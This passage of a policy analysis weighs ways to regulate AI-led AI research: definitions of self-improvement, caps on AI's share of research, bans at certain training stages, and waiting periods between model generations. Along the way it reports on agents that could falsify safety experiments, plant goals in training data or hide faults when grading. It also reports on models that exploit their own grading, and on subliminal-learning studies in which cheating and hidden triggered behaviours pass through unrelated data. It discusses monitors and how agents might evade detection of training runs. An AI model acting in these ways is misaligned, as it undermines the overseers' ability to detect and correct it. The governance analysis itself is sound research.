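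These percentages describe the collection better than they describe the field. They depend on the survey's search terms and on 379 papers added later to cover topics the first search seemed to have neglected. About one in seven of those added papers was largely off topic. Frontier companies also keep much of their most advanced work unpublished. The survey is therefore better evidence of how broad a definition is than of how much dangerous research exists.

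Chen and colleagues also sorted the work by how far people remain involved. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", tests or other models evaluate the changes automatically, while people check the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, AI makes, checks and adopts its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers describe work with a human on the loop. A ban on closed loops would allow that work, even though it would violate a rule that a person must review every change.

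Some methods also make it hard to separate using a model from building one. In test-time training, a model's weights change while it works on a user's request. Other systems leave the model unchanged and rewrite the software around it, including its instructions, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits its own code, tests the resulting versions on programming problems and keeps an archive of them. A ban on AI-led training would not cover changes to the surrounding software.

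A list of forbidden methods would soon need revising. In on-policy self-distillation, for example, one copy of a model sees extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and another copy learns to match its answers without that information. The survey includes 56 papers on this method, which was not a distinct line of research 18 months earlier.

### Four definitions, five cases

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Suppose a regulator is considering four descriptions of the forbidden act:

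- By activity: AI does any of the work of building a frontier model.
- By human involvement: AI makes and adopts a change to a frontier model, or to the way the company trains it, and no person approves the change first.
- By capability: anyone uses a model that scores above a set level on a test of AI research skill for work meant to improve future models.
- By acceleration: AI's work cuts the time needed to reach a given level of capability by at least 10 percent.

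The regulator tries them on five hypothetical projects at one company, whose newest model scores above the set level and whose older model scores below it:

- Chip code: the older model searches for faster versions of the code that runs on the company's chips. An engineer approves the best one, which saves 12 percent of the time.
- Data filter: the newest model writes a program that removes poor text from the training data. An engineer reviews it, and it saves 1 percent.
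- Self-graded training: the older model grades its own answers, and training on the grades changes it automatically overnight. Staff test the finished version before anyone uses it. This saves 3 percent.
- Experiments: the newest model designs and runs hundreds of small experiments on training methods. A researcher chooses which findings to adopt, and they save 15 percent.
- Training run: an agent based on the older model designs and launches a training run for a frontier model, then uses the results to plan the next run. Nobody intervenes for several weeks. The outcome is about as good as the staff would have managed, so it saves nothing.

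| Project | Activity | Human involvement | Capability | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip code | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Data filter | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Self-graded training | Caught | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught |
| Experiments | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Training run | Caught | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The definition by activity covers everything, including work that Amodei puts at the ordinary end of his spectrum. But chip code is not trivial. Google's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that proposes programs and keeps those that score well. It has found faster code for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI training. Chen and colleagues consider it the clearest existing example of AI's output feeding back into AI development.

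The definition based on human involvement is the only other one that covers the unsupervised training run. A smaller system, A-Evolve-Training, has already done something similar. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran all of the post-training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. But people had set its goal and the range of things it could try. As with the 2024 red line, a manager's signature on the plan might be enough to make the run legal. Self-graded training raises the same difficulty, because staff approve the finished model but not the individual adjustments to it.

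The definition by capability depends on which model the company uses, so it covers a harmless data filter but misses the unsupervised run. It makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what the model can do. Compliance should also show up in a company's records of which model did the work. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait takes this approach but adds a test of purpose. As quoted by Häggström, the company will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so someone still has to decide whether writing a data filter is research.

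Defining self-improvement by acceleration has the same weakness as a rate limit, since a company may learn only afterwards that it crossed the line. Company-wide measurements are also hard to trace to a particular project. Salvaggio cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, but an inspector could not tell from these figures which project had broken a limit. Chen and colleagues found no method in the technical literature for showing that a training loop's self-improvement stays within a given threshold.

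None of the four definitions picks out only the experiments and the training run, which are probably the two projects a regulator would most want to examine. A rule against AI choosing which experiments to run would still be ambiguous, because the chip-code search also consists of choosing what to try next, and a company could argue that its staff chose the experiments when they set the goal. Someone would have to judge how much choice was too much, so the rule would again depend on a standard.

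A ban on only full recursive self-improvement could be fairly precise, because in that process nobody approves anything between one generation of AI systems and the next. But to restrict the work companies already do, legislators would have to either accept a broad rule that also restricts harmless work or give someone the power to judge individual cases.

### Whether a ban needs a "self"

Legislators can avoid Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is by leaving the word out of a ban, as the four definitions above do. Those definitions refer only to AI, models and kinds of work. The law can also make the company responsible, so that a regulator doesn't have to identify the offender by working out which system improved itself, which might otherwise be difficult.

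Legislators would still have to decide whether a ban covers a company that has a contractor do the forbidden work or uses a rival's model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a subtler problem in their own classification. If a system improves its answers, then the way it grades them, and then its research methods, they would record three unrelated improvements. A regulator who judged each project separately could make the same mistake.

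Salvaggio also doubts that the loop would keep improving. He compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and some evidence supports him. In one experiment, researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but failed badly at the rest, persisting with approaches that had obviously stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe another study, in which models from three companies criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount they changed fell by 55 percent, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again.

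These results are good evidence that a completely sealed loop tends to stall, but developers have no reason to build one. They can give an agent tests to pass, programs to run and scores to beat. A-Evolve-Training, for example, compared its internal measure with an outside score. When the internal measure kept rising and the outside score didn't, the system began to treat a high internal result as a warning. A ban limited to loops with no outside information would therefore cover systems that tend to stall and miss the ones most likely to keep improving.

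## Could the share of AI research done by AI be capped?

An autonomy cap would limit the share of research that AI agents do on their own. This would avoid some of the trouble of defining self-improvement, because a regulator would only have to determine how the total work is divided between people and AI, rather than rule on each project. A company could use agents for anything from chip code to experiments, as long as people did enough of the work.

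None of the prominent proposals published by late 2026 includes a numerical cap on AI's share of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, come closest. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they note that policymakers may have to decide "whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement in AI R&D", but they don't suggest a level. The think tank IFP would instead set thresholds for particular automated activities that are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies that exceed them to move chips and staff to safety research or new applications. A numerical cap would be hard to set because AI's share of the work at a single company can be anything from zero to over 90 percent, depending on the measure.

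### Over 90 percent, or 26 percent

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. An earlier figure of 80 percent was also a share of code, as State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) pointed out after some people took it to mean that 80 percent of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". Neither figure covers research work other than code, such as choosing an experiment or recognizing that a result is a fluke. If contributions are counted by line, a thousand lines of routine tests outweigh a ten-line change to the training method. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic has conceded that lines of code are an imperfect measure and that an eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

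The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through AI assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. When AI leads, it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. On this scale, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

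This index covers much more of research than a count of code does. But Claude grades Claude's own work, and a company subject to a cap would have a reason to prefer a lenient grader. The sample also excludes work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation that changes a team's plans. A task adds nothing to the 26 percent while AI only collaborates on it but counts in full once AI leads it, so the index can jump. Part of the rise since February may therefore reflect many tasks crossing that boundary at about the same time, even if what people and agents did changed less.

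Suppose a law capped AI's share at 50 percent. Whether Anthropic complied would depend entirely on what the law counted.

| What the law counts | AI's share at Anthropic | Within a 50 percent cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions, September 2026 | Over 90 percent | No |
| Work in which AI at least collaborates, August 2026 | Over 90 percent | No |
| Work that AI leads, August 2026 | About 26 percent | Yes |
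| Work that AI does with full autonomy, August 2026 | None | Yes |

Measuring AI's share by counting decisions would give a different result again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, most of them probably unrelated to AI research. People typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do), and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A cap on AI's share of planning would therefore restrict very little for now, while the same cap on execution would force companies to reverse much of their current practice.

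### Which measures could support a legal limit

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for monitoring automation and its effects. A legal limit would demand more of a measure, because companies would have a reason to change the number without changing their conduct. Some of the 14 don't measure AI's share of research. Tests of research skill measure what AI could do rather than what a company has it do, and counts of sabotage attempts or of defects in AI's work mainly concern oversight. The measures below come closer to measuring AI's share.

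| Measure | Where the data come from | Main problem as a legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views | Surveys of how much AI helps | Answers are subjective |
| AI's role in major decisions | A survey at each decision, such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | Software that classifies what is on their screens | It misses thinking done elsewhere and intrudes on privacy |
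| Number of researchers | Staff records | Funding and the job market also affect it |
| Computing power by use | Records of jobs on the company's chips | Companies may classify the same job differently |
| Capital share of spending | Company accounts | Chip prices and bigger training runs also affect it |
| Permission lists | Records of what agents may do without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

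Surveys are the weakest basis for a limit. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Records of how researchers spend their time are more informative. If researchers who used to write code now spend most of the day instructing agents and checking their output, agents are probably doing most of the hands-on work. But if time spent with AI were capped, the easiest way to comply would be to check the agents' output less. Time records would be a better basis for requiring a minimum amount of review.

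The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. It should rise as companies spend less on salaries and more on chips to run AI agents. Chan and colleagues consider it highly feasible to collect because companies already track these costs for budgets and tax. But the capital share can also change for many reasons that don't affect how much of the research AI does. For example, a company that spends $9 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 90 percent. If chip prices double, the share rises to about 95 percent. If the company instead pays its existing staff another $1 billion, the share falls to about 82 percent.

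Headcount is an unreliable measure of how much AI research has been automated. Until automation is complete, AI can make each remaining researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring almost to the end. A required minimum number of researchers would then have no effect until research was almost fully automated, which would be too late.

Computing power is the easiest of the numerical measures to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A regulator could limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to run its own research agents. But that would be a compute cap, and the agents' share of the research could still grow as they became more efficient.

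Permission lists are probably the best basis for a rule. A law could require human approval before an agent starts a large training run, and an inspector could compare the written permissions with the records of who started each run. Chan and colleagues caution that companies may grant exceptions freely and that approval may be perfunctory. The larger difficulty for supporters of a cap is that such a rule restricts particular actions and sets no limit on the percentage of research done by AI.

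Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Embedded evaluators could help, but the public might still have to trust their findings without seeing the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

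### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose a research programme takes 100 weeks when people do everything. AI then takes over tasks that used to fill a share *s* of that time and finishes them instantly. People still do the rest at their old pace, so the programme now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) weeks. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − *s*).

| Cap on AI's share | Time for 100 weeks of research | Greatest speed-up |
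|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 weeks | 2 times |
| 75 percent | 25 weeks | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 weeks | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 1 week | 100 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies it to coding: if half of researchers' time goes to other work and nothing can substitute for that work, faster coding can at most double their output.

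A cap of 50 percent would tightly limit how much AI could speed up research, while one of 90 percent would allow ten years of research in a single year. Small errors matter a great deal when the cap is high. Lowering a cap from 51 to 50 percent hardly changes the greatest possible speed-up, but lowering it from 99 to 98 percent halves the speed-up. A regulator who could measure AI's share only to within a few percentage points could therefore enforce a cap of 50 percent reasonably well, but could not enforce one of 98 percent. Chan and colleagues describe the same problem with their measures. Automating a single human task that is holding everything up could accelerate progress dramatically but barely change the numbers.

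The formula uses AI's share of the time that people would have taken, so the share of code written by AI can't be substituted directly. If it could, a 90 percent share would mean a tenfold speed-up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code in August 2026, but the company did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, since writing code is only part of research. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

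Real agents are not instant either. If AI did its half of the work five times as fast as people, a 50 percent cap would allow a speed-up of only about 1.7 times. But a company could also speed up the human half by hiring more people or letting AI assist them. If that assistance doubled their speed, the greatest speed-up under a 50 percent cap would be fourfold. A cap that covers only autonomous work therefore has a serious gap, since, according to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, Anthropic's acceleration so far comes mainly from AI helping researchers.

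### Complying on paper

Suppose agents lead 40 of a company's 100 research projects and the law allows them to lead at most 25 percent. The company could comply without changing any of the work by splitting each of the 60 projects that people lead into two. It would then have 160 projects, and the 40 led by agents would be exactly 25 percent. The regulator could fix the size of a project in advance, but research projects vary so much that any definition would be open to dispute.

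A company could also put people's names on work that agents did. An engineer might submit an agent's code as their own, or a researcher might approve a list of 50 experiments with one click and be recorded as having chosen them. Software that labels AI-written code would help with the first case but not the second, because the researcher really did make the final choice. Only someone who knew how much thought went into that choice could tell whether it was nominal.

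Honest compliance could be wasteful. If a company's agents write 900,000 lines of code a month and its staff write 100,000, a 50 percent cap on code would require the company to give up 800,000 of the agents' lines or have its staff write another 800,000 by hand. The company would give staff the simplest code to write, so they would spend their time on it and learn little about how the models work.

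### Keeping people practised

The best argument for a cap is that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors, as Chan and colleagues warn. Companies might also employ far fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to check the agents and only a few to make decisions about dangerous capabilities. With a low enough cap, a company would need a substantial staff who still did research themselves, and the pace of their work would slow everything else.

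Automation can also improve oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept, and people who no longer write routine code have more time for checking. Their attention is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that only about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. A cap that sent engineers back to routine coding would leave them even less time for review. If the aim is to keep people practised, it would be less burdensome to require some hands-on work directly, for example by having every researcher run one project a year without agents. That would do little to slow progress, but it would preserve some of the skill that a cap is supposed to protect.

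A more basic weakness is that AI's share of the work has no fixed relation to the danger. Agents could write nearly all of a company's test scripts and internal dashboards without much risk, while a single agent that retrained a frontier model unsupervised for several weeks could be dangerous even if it accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's projects. A percentage cap also doesn't account for scale. Under a 25 percent cap, a company with 1,000 projects could let agents lead 250 of them, but a small rival would break the law if agents led 90 of its 100. Unless the cap exempted safety research, it would also restrict the automated safety work that Carlsmith wants a pause to make time for. With an exemption, inspectors would again have to decide what each project was for.

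These shares are more useful as a reason to investigate than as a cap. If companies had been required to report them in 2026, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months would have justified sending inspectors to Anthropic, even though nobody could show that 26 percent was dangerous. Companies would also have less reason to split up their projects if a high share led to questions rather than a halt. The warning might still come late, because many of the measures Chan and colleagues propose record automation only after it has happened.

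## Should AI autonomy be barred only at certain stages of training?

A stage rule bars AI agents from acting on their own at chosen stages of a model's development and allows it at the others. Unlike a cap on AI's overall share of the work, it can treat writing a thousand test scripts differently from making one change to a model's rewards. The rule makes sense only if some stages matter much more than others, and stages do differ a great deal, especially in how easily people can reverse a mistake.

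### Eight stages

| Stage | What AI autonomy speeds up | What it could pass on | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research ideas | Deciding what to try next | A bias towards ideas that are easy to score, or neglect of safety | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Writing training code | Programming and debugging | A bug or hidden flaw that affects every later run | Yes for the code, but models trained with it need retraining |
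| Producing and filtering data | The supply of examples | The agent's own traits, or dangerous knowledge | Hard, because deleting the data doesn't remove what the model learned |
| Running small experiments | Finding out which ideas work | False or selectively reported results | Yes, by running them again |
| Launching the main training run | Little, since such runs are few | Every earlier error, at full scale | The company can delete the model but not recover the computing power |
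| Designing rewards | Post-training | Rewards for looking right instead of being right | Partly, by returning to an earlier saved version |
| Evaluating the result | Writing and grading tests | A missed or concealed fault | Yes, if people repeat the tests before anyone uses the model |
| Approving its use | The handover to researchers or customers | Any remaining fault, now with access to real systems | The company can withdraw the model but not the effects of its work |

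Developers go round the first four stages many times before a large run, so the order is only approximate.

People can undo a step only if somebody notices the error. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But Claude also writes most of the code, so the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. Errors in training data are even harder to find. An engineer can locate a bad line of code in a file, but the influence of a bad batch of examples spreads through billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

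Companies would probably lose little for now if agents were barred from the later stages of training. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI working entirely on its own can't yet contribute much to the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life".

### Slowing progress or protecting the successor

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* distinguishes two dangers: people could lose oversight of automated research, and capabilities could rise faster than governments and safety measures can adapt. A rule that bars autonomy at certain stages of training to prevent one of these dangers may do little about the other.

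If the aim is to slow progress, the rule should target the cycle of devising a training method, coding it and testing it in small experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of that cycle, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If agents multiply the combined labour of people and agents by ten and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If computing power also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add computing power as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half. Barring agents from running experiments would therefore remove only part of the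 cause of the acceleration. Limiting the computing power available for experiments might slow progress more reliably, and inspectors wouldn't have to find out whether a person or an agent launched each experiment.

If the aim is to stop a model from shaping its successor, the important stages are data, rewards and evaluation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* describes how an agent with bad goals could use each of them. It could plant those goals in training data it writes, or fail to report harmful behaviour when it grades another model. It could also falsify the results of a safety experiment, so a few experiments matter too.

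All of this can happen without a model intending it. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in current models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Rewards can also go wrong. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where it can't. Models that grade themselves also learn to exploit their own grading.

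### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best evidence that data needs special treatment comes from experiments on subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. Then they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

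The student model often names the teacher model's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in a smaller Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues repeated the work with more varied settings, and in one of them the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9 percent to 50 percent.

In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) begins its theory with an idealized single training step, which shows why this might matter. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One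 step of training to reduce the squared difference shifts the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this shift and Δ is η|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this guarantee no longer holds.

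Later studies reach different conclusions about how necessary the shared start is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models and found transfer between models with different starting weights, data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, 19 percent did, and the median rise was under 1 percentage point.

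Starting from the same model mattered less in on-policy distillation, another common method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models that Tang and colleagues tried, even though they had removed references to bears from the text.

More worrying traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its number sequences, and on the probabilities it gave to the possible numbers, cheated or tried to in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the untrained model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its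 students answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for other prompts, though their training data contained no names or French.

The effect is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it vanished when training adjusted all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues got transfer while adjusting all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that the same thing happens in commercial training.

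The experiments show that reading the data or filtering out suspicious words is not enough to keep a teacher's traits from reaching its student, though they don't show how often this happens at frontier companies. Scrambling the data may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text destroyed the signal in earlier studies. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference. A rule requiring people to inspect training data would therefore miss the problem, and restricting which models may write the data would be better.

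### A rule for the main run and the final evaluation

A rule could require people to approve the main training run and to design and run the final evaluation, while letting AI agents do the rest. Under this rule, a company could use its current model, A, as a research agent to develop a successor, B. Agents based on A would choose the methods, write the code, run several hundred small experiments, and prepare B's training data and rewards. A committee would approve the main training run, and staff would then test B on questions that no agent has seen.

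The rule prevents agents from committing the company's largest block of computing power by themselves. It also gives the company an evaluation of B that A had no part in. If B has learned to satisfy A's grading without doing the work well, it will score highly on A's tests and poorly on the staff's, and the company will be able to see the problem by comparing the scores. Staff should also catch crude bugs and open misbehaviour.

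Staff could still miss a trait that appears only in rare circumstances. If B had the habit of answering in French at the rate Dubiński and colleagues found, ten questions with female names would give staff about a 93 percent chance of seeing it at least once, but ten thousand questions without such a name would probably not reveal it. Staff would have to guess the trigger with no help from the training data. The committee would rely on experiments that A ran and reported, so even careful reviewers could approve the run on false evidence.

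The rule wouldn't slow the company much either. Suppose a new generation takes 26 weeks when people do everything, including two weeks for sign-off and evaluation. If agents cut the other 24 weeks to six, the total falls to eight and the company moves more than three times as fast. Those two weeks would then be a quarter of the schedule instead of a thirteenth, so managers would face more pressure to shorten them.

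Read literally, the rule also lets agents approve B's use after people have tested it, regardless of the results. Legislators would need to reserve that decision for people as well. They could also forbid A from writing data or grading answers for any model that shares its base model, and require the company to use an unrelated model or human-written material instead. Judging by Tang and colleagues' results, this would probably reduce the transfer of traits through training text but not end it, and it might help less with on-policy distillation.

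Agents could also improve a model through many runs, each too small to count as the main one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends tools that can detect unauthorized training runs even when agents try to evade them. An inspector would need such tools to know that the run the committee approved was the only large one.

### When training never stops

The main objection to any rule based on training stages is that the stages are merging. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the data, the teacher judges it and the weights change in one short step, so a ban on agents producing data and a ban on agents designing rewards would cover the same operation. The final stage on Anthropic's timeline is a Claude that Claude continuously improves, with no obvious main training run and no final evaluation. People also could not approve each small step. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made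 over a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them.

The rule is best applied to each version of a model that people or agents use, rather than to a phase of training. Training can continue indefinitely, but a company can freeze a copy, have people evaluate it, and keep the previous version in service until they finish. Chen and colleagues' survey suggests where to draw the boundary. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, weight changes made while handling a request can last for a session, and changes to the software around a model can accumulate indefinitely. A regulator could exempt changes that disappear by the end of a session and count the rest as part of the next version.

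Sign-off for the main run could work similarly. The company would add up the computing power used by every update since the last approval. Two hundred updates that each used 0.5 percent of the main run's allowance would then need the same permission as one large run. The company would need complete records of what ran on its chips. A total would also miss small updates with large effects. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, training on a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, passed on about 90 percent as much of the preference as training on 20,000. People would therefore have to evaluate every new version, however little computing power it used.

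That would force a company that updates its model daily to collect the changes into, say, monthly versions. The delay would be tolerable for most improvements, but a fix for a security hole can't wait a month. The law would need an exception for urgent repairs, limited to returning to an earlier approved version or switching off a function. A broader exception would let companies call any update a repair.

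## How much would a mandatory wait between model generations slow progress?

Under a waiting period, AI agents could work at any stage of a model's development, but the company would have to wait a set time before using its newest model for that work. This wait directly limits self-improvement, unlike two delays it is easily confused with. If a company delays training its next model, its researchers keep improving their methods with the models they have. If it delays public release, its researchers can still use the new model from the first day.

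### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's own delays

Amodei's November essay proposes a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, that a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. It would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable until the wait ended. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in check by absorbing neutrons.

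Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days and covers each model that advances the frontier. The company calls it an experiment. The wait restricts only research aimed at improving capabilities, so Anthropic could immediately sell a new model or use it for safety research.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. More than 100 technical staff moved from capabilities teams to safety-related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

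### Why a wait slows research less than it seems to

During a 60-day wait, researchers and agents continue their research with the best model that has already finished its wait. That model is only slightly worse than the new one, so the company loses only the extra progress it would have made with the new model.

A simple calculation shows how large that difference might be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) measures AI's contribution to programming as the speed-up minus one. If AI makes work three times as fast, its contribution is two, because people alone would account for the other one. The same measure can be used for research as a whole. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every four months. A company that has to use models *L* months behind its newest then gets the newest model's contribution divided by 2^(*L*/4). The divisor is about 1.4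 for a two-month lag and about 4.8 for a nine-month lag.

The table applies this to two cases, one in which the newest model would make research 1.7 times as fast and one in which it would make research ten times as fast. The first is roughly the speedup that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic in late 2026, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Lag | AI's contribution divided by | Research speed instead of 1.7 | Research speed instead of 10 |
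|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

A wait therefore slows research only a little while people still contribute much of the speed, and more once AI does most of the work. The effect also depends on how fast models are improving. If AI's contribution doubled every two months instead of every four, a two-month wait would halve that contribution. This is a good property for a speed limit, because the same wait slows research more when progress is faster. But at the four-month rate, if AI would otherwise make research ten times as fast as people could manage alone, a two-month wait would still leave it more than seven times as fast.

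The calculation leaves out a feedback loop that makes waits more effective. It assumes that AI's contribution doubles on a fixed schedule, in which case a 60-day wait could not delay any later milestone by more than 60 days. In practice, better models come from research, which the wait slows. The next model arrives late and starts its own wait late, so the model after that arrives even later. To estimate the total delay, forecasters need to model the whole loop.

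### What the forecasters' models predict

Gould and Bostock added the waits to the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project. A day earlier, Lifland published figures from the project's own modelling for two milestones that come before superintelligence. The first is full automation of AI research, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

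| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delay grows with each milestone, as expected from the feedback, but it remains modest. Häggström's mocking estimate of an 84-day delay from Anthropic's 14-day waits is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, because he generously assumed that no progress would happen while the company waited.

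Lifland also made assumptions that increase the estimated delay. He assumes the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that could adopt small improvements immediately would lose less time. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes Anthropic would keep it throughout the takeoff, though the company has so far promised only an experiment. All his numbers are medians from wide distributions.

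The two sets of results come from the same family of models, so they don't confirm each other. If that family misrepresents how AI speeds up research, both are wrong in the same way. Its forecasts have also changed quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the whole group expected it during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. That assessment was uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. And if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, withholding the newest model from researchers would not address most of the cause.

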